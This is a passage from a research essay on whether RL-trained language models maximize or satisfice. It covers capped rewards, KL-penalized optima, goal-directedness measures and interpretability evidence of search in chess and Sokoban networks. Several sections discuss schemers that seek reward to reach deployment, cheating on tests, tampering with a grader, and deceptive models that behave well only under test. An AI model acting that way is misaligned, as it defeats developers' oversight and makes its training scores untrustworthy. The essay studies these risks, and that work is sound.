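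There are also several kinds of fitness-seeker. In basic policy-gradient training, the reinforcement for an action depends on its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones usually counting for less:

G<sub>t</sub> = r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

A policy could optimize for a high return on its current action, or for a high reward over the whole episode. Language models usually get a single reward at the end, in which case both objectives lead to the same behaviour. A third kind of policy would optimize for being deployed and would sacrifice reward to achieve that.

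### What tips the balance

When several motivations do equally well in training, influences other than reward, which Mallen calls "implicit priors", decide between them. One of these, simplicity, favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal that applies everywhere is reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit. But a schemer also has to keep track of why it is seeking fitness, and be ready to stop when that no longer serves its long-term goal. Training never uses this extra reasoning, so it may fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and has since acknowledged that the model ignores how an AI's own reflection affects its motivations, which could be the main influence.

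*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, puts the argument about generality into a mathematical toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, the average reward in one environment is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

where s is the average reward of attempts that involve such reasoning, and l is the average reward of the rest. Training raises p when s is greater than l. It also improves both skills, so l may catch up before p has grown much. More environments can change the outcome, because the habit of asking what the grader wants may carry over from one environment to the next, while local skills may not. In the simulations, reward-seeking then wins even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at first, the more environments it needs.

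This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The essay proposes experiments to check such assumptions, several of which it calls unrealistic. One commenter noted that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward, so varied training might mostly strengthen ordinary general skills. Højmark and colleagues found that sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew during a reinforcement learning run, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that varied training caused the growth.

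The result also depends on the starting model. In the example of the distressed user, the capped reward reinforces each plainly helpful reply as much as each flattering one. But plain help starts out fifty times as common, so the total push towards it is fifty times as strong. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* proves, for a simple policy that chooses among three options, that when two options are equally good and training uses exact averages, the one that starts out more common keeps extending its lead. With small samples, luck in the first few batches can decide which one becomes dominant.

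Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motivations. In one simulation, an aligned and a misaligned pattern of motivation succeeded equally often in training, but the misaligned one usually failed in a new situation. Three runs that started with different mixtures of the two patterns looked identical throughout training. Only the run that started with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new situation.

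*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) produced a similar effect in a language model that could answer as either of two characters, Alice or Bob. Training on Bob's set of questions raised accuracy on that set and cut accuracy on Alice's to 0%, even though the underlying questions were identical. A probe showed that the model now almost always answered as Bob, so the researchers concluded that training had selected a character rather than destroyed the ability to answer. The experiment shows that such selection can happen, but Alice and Bob are artificial. Brown and Young (2026) point out in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that how goals generalize in more natural training is still poorly understood. They have begun to study this by testing agents from more than 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar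 environments.

### One cap, several aims

Very different policies can earn the same capped reward when they answer the distressed user:

| What the policy pursues | Its reply | Uncapped score | Capped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest possible proxy score | Flattery | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| A proxy score of at least 0.6 | Anything except the brush-off | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.6 |
| The user's benefit, without limit | Very attentive help | 0.8 | 0.6 |
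| No overall goal, only a bundle of habits | Plain help | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A schemer would also earn 0.6, since it would give whatever reply kept it on course for deployment.

The cap removes flattery's advantage, along with every other reward-based reason for training to prefer one of these policies to another. Which policy emerges then depends on the starting model, the variety of the training and chance. Only one of the four policies aims for "good enough", and a developer who sees an average of 0.6 can't tell which one training has produced.

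A cap also does not always produce a tie. Geodesic describes a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can cheat successfully on all of them. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, honesty averages 0.8 and cheating averages 1. With each score capped at 0.6, the averages are 0.48 and 0.6. Cheating still scores higher because it fails less often, and a cap does not change the failure rates.

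The policies in the table could behave very differently from one another after training. Suppose the assistant gains access to the program that calculates its score. The policy that aims for at least 0.6 might set the score to 0.6 and stop working. The one that aims to benefit the user would have no use for the program, but it might push more help on the user than anyone asked for. The bundle of habits would do whatever most resembled its training. Mallen suggests an "honest test" along these lines, in which developers give a model real control over its own weights and training in an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

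A policy motivated only to get a passing score might cause developers fairly little trouble. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should often give an AI what it wants when that is easy to provide, as a high score from a grader would be. The AI then has less reason to work around them. The essay's main concern is that other motivations may take over. If an AI's motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned, satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part to direct most of its behaviour. Similarly, several replies may reach a threshold of 0.6, and the policy's other motivations then determine which one it gives, so it can satisfice on its score while maximizing something else.

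### Acting as though it wants something

A defender of the training-only view can accept nearly all of this but object to the word "motivation". If the term only summarizes how a policy responds to different inputs, a policy can have the motivation of a reward-seeker without comparing any replies at run time. Mallen largely agrees. A policy that seeks a high return on each action doesn't have to reason about return every time, because it can store most of that reasoning in advance. In Mallen's words, "It just needs to behave as though it wants return", meaning that it needs to generalize in a way that tends to optimize return.

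A policy like that could be entirely amortized by Millidge's definition. It would not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition either, which requires an actual search. *Physics of RL* requires more than Mallen does, since its reward-seekers habitually reason about wanting reward, but this reasoning is still not quite the same as search. One commenter on the essay distinguished planning ahead from treating the grader as something the policy can influence. A policy with no foresight could tamper with its grader by accident, receive a high reward and learn to do it again, while a careful planner could treat the grader as fixed and go to extreme lengths to satisfy it.

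The behavioral selection model describes how policies generalize, so it can be right even if no trained policy ever searches. The claim that some policies do search needs separate evidence from inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent goals, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such goals.

Proponents of the learned-optimizer view can reply that motivations help predict behaviour whatever produces them. People who care a lot about status tend to pursue titles and public recognition, and one can predict this without knowing what in their brains produces it. Similarly, a capable policy that acts as though it wants a high score should find new ways to get one when they become available, while a set of habits probably won't. This is a good reply about forecasting behaviour, but Armstrong's argument also depends on the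 policy actually comparing ways of choosing.

### When Armstrong's argument regains force

Armstrong's argument matters mainly for the policy whose goal is a score of at least 0.6, and only when that policy, like Sally, predicts that it will fall short and can change how it chooses. A policy that pursues the user's benefit without limit is already a maximizer, and a bundle of habits has no target that could make it one.

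A coding assistant with tools could be in that position. Suppose its first attempts at a program score 0.4 on the available tests. It could write a script that generates a thousand variations and keeps the highest-scoring one. This script is a maximizer and may well select a program that exploits a flaw in the tests. But a script that stopped at the first variation to reach 0.6 would also meet the target, usually with less computation. So although the assistant has a reason to write a search script, it has no clear reason to make the script maximize.

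Armstrong's argument is weaker when ordinary work already reaches the target. If the policy is 99% sure of scoring 0.6 by doing its job, a plan to seize control of the grader is worth considering only if the plan has a better than 99% chance of success. This reasoning holds if the policy cares about each reply separately and believes its developers will score it as promised.

It also depends on the policy's exact goal. A policy that maximizes its certainty of scoring 0.6 can always look for more certainty, like the paperclip maker that keeps recounting. A policy that must keep its expected score above 0.6 forever may instead avoid learning anything new. Armstrong described this problem in reply to a commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* who suggested an agent that would want to go on satisficing. Under a rule against ever falling below the threshold, he argued, the agent would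 blind itself or switch itself off once it reached its target, so that new information could never lower its expectations. A policy with any of these goals could earn the full capped reward in training.

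## The view that the words describe behaviour, whatever the mechanism

On the behavioural view, "maximizing" and "satisficing" describe what a policy does across a range of conversations, much as "punctual" describes a train that arrives on time, whatever the reason. The policy need not contain a goal or a search, so an assistant can satisfice without deliberating. Its replies must reliably reach some level, and it must show no tendency to favour higher-scoring replies among those that do.

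This view drops the search from Simon's definition. His two house sellers, one following a rule of thumb and the other calculating the best acceptance price, would count as the same kind of chooser as long as they accepted and refused the same offers.

### Optimal programs that need not optimize

AI researchers separated what a designer optimizes from what a program does long before language models. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) start from the problem that no real machine can always take the best action, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will find the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Choosing the best amount of thinking before each move doesn't solve the problem, since that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

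Their solution is to optimize programs instead of actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L<sub>M</sub> is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments it may face, and V is the expected utility of the results. Finding this program is the designer's job. The utility function also belongs to the designer, and the program may or may not contain a representation of it. Russell and Subramanian define an agent by its behaviour: "What counts in the first instance is what it does". They see a parallel in ethics, where some utilitarians moved from judging single acts to judging general rules.

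One of their examples has three decision procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and gives a result worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives 0.7. If the deadline is 6 seconds away, the best program runs the second procedure without comparing it to the others, although the designer had to compare all three to find that program.

The best program can also be a satisficer. Suppose the designer wants one program that works well however much delay turns out to reduce a result's value. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and stops once a result reaches the designer's aspiration level. With an aspiration level of 0.7, the program runs the first procedure twice and then the third, which takes 11 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, this takes less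 than 3 seconds, so it finishes sooner than the original machine would by running the third procedure straight away. They prove more generally that if the value of a result depends on time in a predictable way, a program of this kind with a suitable aspiration level needs only a machine that is faster by a constant factor to match any other program in complex enough environments.

So a designer who maximizes can have good reason to build a program that satisfices. In Russell and Subramanian's view, Simon's work on satisficing lacked this step. He could find the best aspiration level for some problems, but he took the rest of the agent's design as given.

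Training an assistant fits the same scheme. The training algorithm searches over weights, and the trained policy is the program it finds. The fit is loose because training rarely finds the best possible program and nobody has comparable proofs for large networks. Still, the comparison shows that "the training maximizes" and "the policy satisfices" can both be true of one assistant.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

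Whether a capped reward actually produces such a policy is a mathematical question in the simplest case, because KL-penalized training has an exact optimum. Take a single conversation and leave x out of the notation. The training algorithm looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) r(y) − β Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y))

while adding up to 1. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another can't bring any gain. The derivative of the objective with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every reply:

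r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π<sub>ref</sub>(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes this derivation, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the optimum is unique. One can rewrite the whole objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

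In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as updating beliefs on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for this kind of training, because its target is a distribution over replies rather than the single best one. On their reading, the optimal policy isn't strictly a maximizer even without a cap, since it sometimes gives lower-scoring replies.

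For any two replies a and b, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = (π<sub>ref</sub>(a) / π<sub>ref</sub>(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw two consequences from this. The odds of one reply over another grow exponentially with the difference in their scores, so with a small β nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring replies. If two replies have the same score, their odds stay the same as under the reference policy, however weak the penalty is. The researchers regard the second consequence as a defect because correct answers that start out rare stay rare, but it is an advantage for developers who worry about flattery.

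### How a cap shows up in the policy

The figures below are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published experiment. They are for the invented example of the distressed user with β set to 0.1, assuming that training reaches the exact optimum and that the assistant chooses a whole reply in a single step.

| Reply | Reference policy | Optimum for the uncapped score | Optimum for the score capped at 0.6 |
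|---|---|---|---|
| Brush-off | 30% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain help | 50% | 43.8% | 70.9% |
| Very attentive help | 19% | 45.3% | 26.9% |
| Flattery that breeds dependence | 1% | 10.7% | 1.4% |

With the uncapped score, flattery has a weight of 0.01 × e<sup>9.5</sup>, or about 134. The weights of all four replies add up to about 1,251, so flattery's share is 10.7%. Its odds relative to plain help have risen from 1:50 to about 1:4. With the cap, the weights of the three replies above the threshold are all multiplied by e<sup>6</sup>, so flattery's odds relative to plain help stay at 1:50. Its share rises slightly, to 1.4%, only because brush-offs have almost disappeared and their probability is split among the other replies.

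Weakening the penalty makes the contrast much larger. With the uncapped score, flattery reaches 44% of replies when β is 0.05 and more than 99.99% when β is 0.01. With the cap, it cannot exceed one reply in seventy, which is its share of the reference policy's acceptable replies.

As β approaches zero, the capped optimum becomes the reference policy with the brush-offs removed. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar target for a dialogue system that must never curse, in which replies with curses get probability zero and all others keep their original proportions. A selector that drew replies from the reference policy and sent the first to score at least 0.6 would produce the same distribution as the capped optimum in this limit. The trained policy doesn't draw and check replies as the selector does, but a user couldn't tell the two apart by their replies.

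In this sense, a threshold in the objective can pass into the policy without the number 0.6 being stored in the weights. Compared with the reference policy, only score differences below the threshold have changed the odds of one reply over another. The exact threshold may be impossible to recover from behaviour alone, since a cap of 0.5 with β at 0.075 would produce an identical policy here.

The cap also removes the advantage of very attentive help, even though such help is better than plain help. Very attentive help makes up 45% of replies at the uncapped optimum and only 27% at the capped one. The cap is still worthwhile in this example, because the average true benefit is 0.71 with it and 0.68 without it, but that result depends on flattery being so harmful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) warns that clipping rewards removes any incentive to take very large gains or losses into account,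 so a cap can itself misrepresent what the developers want.

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but raised the model's win rate, the share of comparisons that its replies won. Lowering the ceiling on the reward had a similar effect.

Real training may still miss the optimum in the table. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested simple models that choose each symbol from the previous one alone. From eight random starting models, training on the KL-penalized objective pushed the share of valid outputs towards 100%, but the outputs lost nearly all their variety and moved away from the target distribution. Other models of the same kind came much closer to the target. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM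 Reasoning* (2025) proves that, even with a penalty, a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if it was already common under the base model. So an assistant might not keep the odds of 1 to 50 even if its developers cap the reward and include the penalty.

### Ties without a penalty

When β is zero, the best policy for the uncapped score is to flatter every time, because flattery is the highest-scoring reply. With the cap, plain help and flattery score the same, so every policy that never brushes the user off does equally well, whatever mix of the two it uses.

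Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the equivalent result for training in which an automatic checker gives correct answers 1 and incorrect ones 0. All policies that give only correct answers score equally well on this objective, whether they repeat one correct answer or spread their probability evenly over all of them. The dynamics of training determine how the policy distributes its probability among the correct answers.

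Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the simplest policy-gradient method breaks the tie. Their model has one adjustable number for each outcome, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. If training follows the exact gradient, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt log(p<sub>i</sub>/p<sub>j</sub>) = p<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>a<sub>j</sub>

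where a is an outcome's advantage, its score minus the policy's current average. If the two scores are equal, so are the advantages, and the rate becomes a(p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>). As long as the advantage is positive, the commoner outcome gains on the rarer one.

In the example, the cap gives the three acceptable replies the same advantage, so plain help, the most common of them at the start, increases its lead. Solving the equation numerically until brush-offs fall to 1% of replies gives about 90% plain help, 8% very attentive help and 0.3% flattery. That is less flattery than at the KL-penalized optimum, but only because flattery was rare to begin with. If the reference policy had flattered half of all distressed users and given plain help to one in a hundred, the same equation and cap would have raised flattery to about 90%, compared with 71% at the KL-penalized optimum.

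Geodesic's proof about a policy with three options, described in the previous section, is a case of the same dynamics, and chance again plays a role because samples are small. A reply missing from a batch becomes less likely when the algorithm reinforces others. In toy experiments by Lochab and colleagues, an arbitrary one of the correct answers took over even when all of them started out equally likely. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a similarly simple policy and small enough steps, that training without a penalty eventually settles on a single option with probability 1.

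Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a gentler tendency in the language-model and robotics experiments in *RL's Razor*. When many policies could solve a new task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones close to the starting model in KL divergence. In the example, the closest policy that never brushes anyone off is the filtered reference policy, at 0.36 nats. Always giving plain help is 0.69 nats away, and always flattering is 4.6 nats away. The softmax equation moves past the closest policy, but both results make a collapse into flattery unlikely if flattery starts out rare.

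An unlucky training run could still produce a policy that always gives the highest-scoring reply. An observer would reasonably describe that policy as a maximizer of the uncapped score, even though training gave no extra reward for scores above 0.6. On the behavioural view, the observer would be right, because the label depends on what the policy does and not on how it was trained.

### Whether every behaviour maximizes something

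A common objection is that the behavioural labels are empty, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. One can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum even provides a recipe. Any policy π that gives every reply some probability is the exact optimum for the score

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y))

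By this recipe, the policy trained on the capped reward maximizes an uncapped score, and so does an assistant that answers at random.

The objection works only if the observer can choose the score after seeing the behaviour. If the observer fixes the score and the reference policy in advance, the labels can turn out to be false. In the example, the observer would sample replies from the trained policy and compare their frequencies with the reference policy's. Two hundred replies would include about 21 cases of flattery at the uncapped optimum and about three at the capped one. A policy that brushed everybody off would be neither a maximizer nor a satisficer of this score.

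Several published measures of goal-directedness work in this way, by fixing a goal and then asking how well the behaviour fits it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R<sub>π</sub>] − E[R<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[R<sub>c</sub>] − E[R<sub>0</sub>])

where R<sub>π</sub> is the model's result on a task, R<sub>0</sub> is the result of acting at random, and R<sub>c</sub> is the best result that the model's own abilities would allow. A value of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Dividing by R<sub>c</sub> separates a model that can't do the task from one that could but doesn't.

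In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block any number of times with a noisy instrument. To find R<sub>c</sub>, they first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that carefully every time. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, thirty times on each version of a task, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its performance but didn't make it fully goal-directed.

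Stopping after one measurement looks a lot like satisficing, but Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained these models to keep their outputs short and finish on time, which would discourage careful measuring. They also had to exclude reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a value of 1 and may have reached it on some tasks.

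A value below 1 doesn't by itself distinguish a satisficer from a weak maximizer. In the distressed-user example, with the reference policy in place of random action and constant flattery as the best result, the formula gives the uncapped optimum 0.53 and the capped optimum 0.41, which look like different degrees of maximizing. Measured by the capped score instead, they get 0.99 and 0.97, because a policy that pursues high scores also clears the threshold. The two policies differ in the odds they give to different acceptable replies, which neither measure shows. A more direct test would offer a model better and better options above the threshold and see whether it takes them.

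Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, found its way to a goal square in a grid, comparing each move with the shortest route. The model made more mistakes as grids became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so its behaviour seemed to depend on the task and not the particular layout. When it needed a key to open a door, the model succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. The researchers could identify the key as a distraction only because they had fixed the goal first. If they had been free to add "likes keys" to the goal afterwards, many of the wrong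 moves would have counted as right.

Specifying a goal is harder outside a grid. Arghal and colleagues cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which argues that behavioural measures have problems when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when there is uncertainty or more than one agent. "Good enough help for a distressed person" is a coarse goal. A developer can still measure the assistant against the proxy score, because it is a definite number, but the result then describes the assistant's relation to the proxy and not to the user's benefit.

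### Whether the description holds on new inputs

The more serious objection is that a description may hold on training conversations but fail on others. The formula gives the optimum for each conversation separately, as though the policy's probabilities for one could be set without affecting any other. A real network uses the same weights for all conversations, so its replies to a conversation unlike any in training depend on how those weights generalize. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have fitted the description "goes to the coin" on every training level, but it kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

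Sally the satisficer, from the example about Armstrong's argument, shows the same problem. She might have accepted 9 paperclips every time someone offered them. The description "satisfices at 9" would fit that record until she had the chance to rewrite herself, and then she would become a maximizer. The record would not have distinguished her from an agent that always takes 9 out of habit.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derive theoretical bounds on what an observer of its behaviour can predict about its actions in a new environment. The bounds limit what behavioural data can provide, so better analysis of the same data can't overcome them. Deception makes prediction harder still because, as Arghal and colleagues note, a system with misaligned goals could behave well in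 tests whenever that served those goals.

A defender of the behavioural view can answer that such descriptions always apply to a limited range of conditions. An engineer who calls a steel tough means that it is tough at certain temperatures, and the claim is still informative even though the same steel shatters in extreme cold. Similarly, a developer can say that an assistant satisfices in conversations with distressed users and leave open what it does with access to its own grader. Developers can also extend the range with little effort. They usually still have the reference model, so for any new kind of conversation they can sample replies from it and from the trained model, score them, and check whether the relative odds of the acceptable replies have changed.

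This view works well for every situation that developers can think of and stage convincingly, but it doesn't help with those they can't stage. For example, a capable model might be able to tell a real opportunity to take control of the grader from a test. In such situations, the main evidence beyond past behaviour is what goes on inside the model.

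## Does a trained model search before it answers?

Several groups have looked inside trained networks and report finding planning there. The training-only view predicts that a policy produces its replies without comparing candidates, while the learned-optimizer view predicts that some policies search.

"Planning" can mean three things, though. Suppose the assistant is about to answer the distressed user. First, it may represent a future step, so that its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) encode that the reply will end with a helpline number before the first word is written. Second, it may compare alternatives, such as ending with the helpline number or with a compliment. Third, it may score the alternatives and look for the one with the highest score. Only the third is explicit optimization. A model that goes through alternatives and settles on the first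 adequate one satisfices in Simon's full sense. A model that only represents a future step is neither optimizing nor satisficing.

A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the output may not depend on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can delete some activations (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, defines a standard for each kind of evidence. A place in the network is "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is "causally active"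 only if swapping in activations from a poem with another rhyme shifts the output towards that rhyme.

### Chess without a search tree

Chess programs traditionally search through future moves, so chess is a good test of how well a network can play without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from ten million human games. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. The largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

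This player never looks ahead, but it does compare. To choose a move in position s, the program runs the network once for each legal move a and plays the one with the highest estimate:

â = argmax<sub>a</sub> Q̂(s, a)

That is explicit optimization, one move deep, using a score the network has learned in advance. A few lines of ordinary code outside the network compare the scores. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to name the best move directly. In tests with smaller networks, this version solved 65.7% of puzzles, while the version that scores every move solved 83.3%. The scoring network had far more training examples, and a test with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this, rather than the comparison, explained the difference.

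One flaw in the player resembles a capped reward. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore scored the same, and in very strong positions several other moves could also reach the top score. The program was still maximizing, but it had no basis for choosing among moves tied at the top. It sometimes switched between winning plans until the small risks of a mistake added up and it drew or even lost. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose when the five best moves all scored above 99%. An assistant that compared replies by a capped score might similarly switch between two good ways of helping in a long conversation without finishing either.

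### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and tested whether the network still looks ahead in its single pass over each position. Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could guess where it would store information about a future move.

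The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In each one they patched in activations from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply mattered unusually often. Patching it in the network's tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55. A single number, one of about 1.5 million like it, controls how much information flows from the later square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting that number to zero cut the log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

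So the network represents a future step and uses it. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it weighs one line of play against another, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) did, using 609 puzzles in which two moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one move raised the odds of the other. Patching the square of a later move in the same line often did so too, which suggests that the network considers the consequences of both moves. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but these were weak and depended heavily on the type of puzzle. He warns that these methods can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

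Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the correct move at some intermediate layer but chose a different one in its final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Patching and ablation gave much the same results as in puzzles the network solves, so the look-ahead was still working. The late layers had shifted towards safe play, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

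Leela's network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the overridden puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network produces these estimates only when it receives the resulting positions as new inputs, so they weren't available when it chose. Still, a player that reliably picked the move it would rate highest could not produce this pattern.

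Sandmann and colleagues found that this network passes up a brilliant sacrifice for a solid move because a habit that makes sense in most games overrides its look-ahead in the others. The solid move sometimes still wins, so someone who saw only the games might call the network a satisficer, but they found no level at which it stops looking. They point to similar cases in language models, where researchers could read the right answer from intermediate layers but a tendency to agree with the user overrode it in later ones. Evidence of look-ahead in an assistant would therefore leave open whether the look-ahead determines what it says.

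### A search that stops at the first workable route

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

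Their probes could predict from the activations which way the agent would later move and push. To test whether these plans controlled its behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then steered the activations so that they represented the short route as one the agent would never take. Over 200 levels, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer the researchers changed. Steering the planned route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, whereas steering in random directions worked at most about a third of the time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic, consisting mainly of examples in which it begins a promising route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with another.

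*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar network plans. The network stores its plans in groups of activations, each of which represents movement in one direction. Clearing the memory of these groups cut the share of levels it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining groups. The network extends a route one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. If the route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. When the researchers made those values positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. After the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

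This network clearly compares alternatives, but oddly, its stored plans contain no measure of length, even though shorter routes earned more reward in training, which deducted 0.1 for every step. Once a route connects a box to a target, it suppresses the others, and short routes usually win because the network completes them sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues removed that advantage in a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route. When they started the network with both routes two squares from completion, it chose the 13-step route. When the 13-step route needed three more squares and the 7-step route needed two, it chose the 7-step route.

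Judged by the training reward, this is satisficing in Simon's full sense. The network searches for a route that works and commits to the first one it completes, even if the box then has to travel six squares further than necessary. Nobody had capped its reward, and training favoured the shortest solution, but the resulting search stops at the first workable route because on ordinary levels that is nearly always the shortest. The demonstration used one specially built level, and when both routes were completed at the same time, the network took the one with the stronger activations. One could therefore also say that the network maximizes the strength of its activations, but nobody would have chosen that score in advance.

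Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers, the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, exist. The claim is reasonable if "this route connects the box to the target" counts as an objective. Whether or not it does, the network searches, even though its training algorithm used reward only to update it. That algorithm belongs to the same broad family as the policy-gradient methods used on assistants. The training-only view therefore can't rest on the inference that a model trained this way does not search.

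Millidge doubted that language models search internally because a single pass has no loops. The Sokoban network does have loops, since it runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its plans over from one move to the next. Leela's network has none. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) suggests that this restricts search less than one might think. It constructs a transformer for searching a network of linked points whose horizon, the distance it can look ahead, is

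1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup>

where k is the number of layers. Five layers give a horizon of 5 steps, and ten layers give 129. The proof that training can reach this design assumes carefully chosen examples with the reasoning written out, so it shows what is possible and not what ordinary training produces.

### Planning a rhyme

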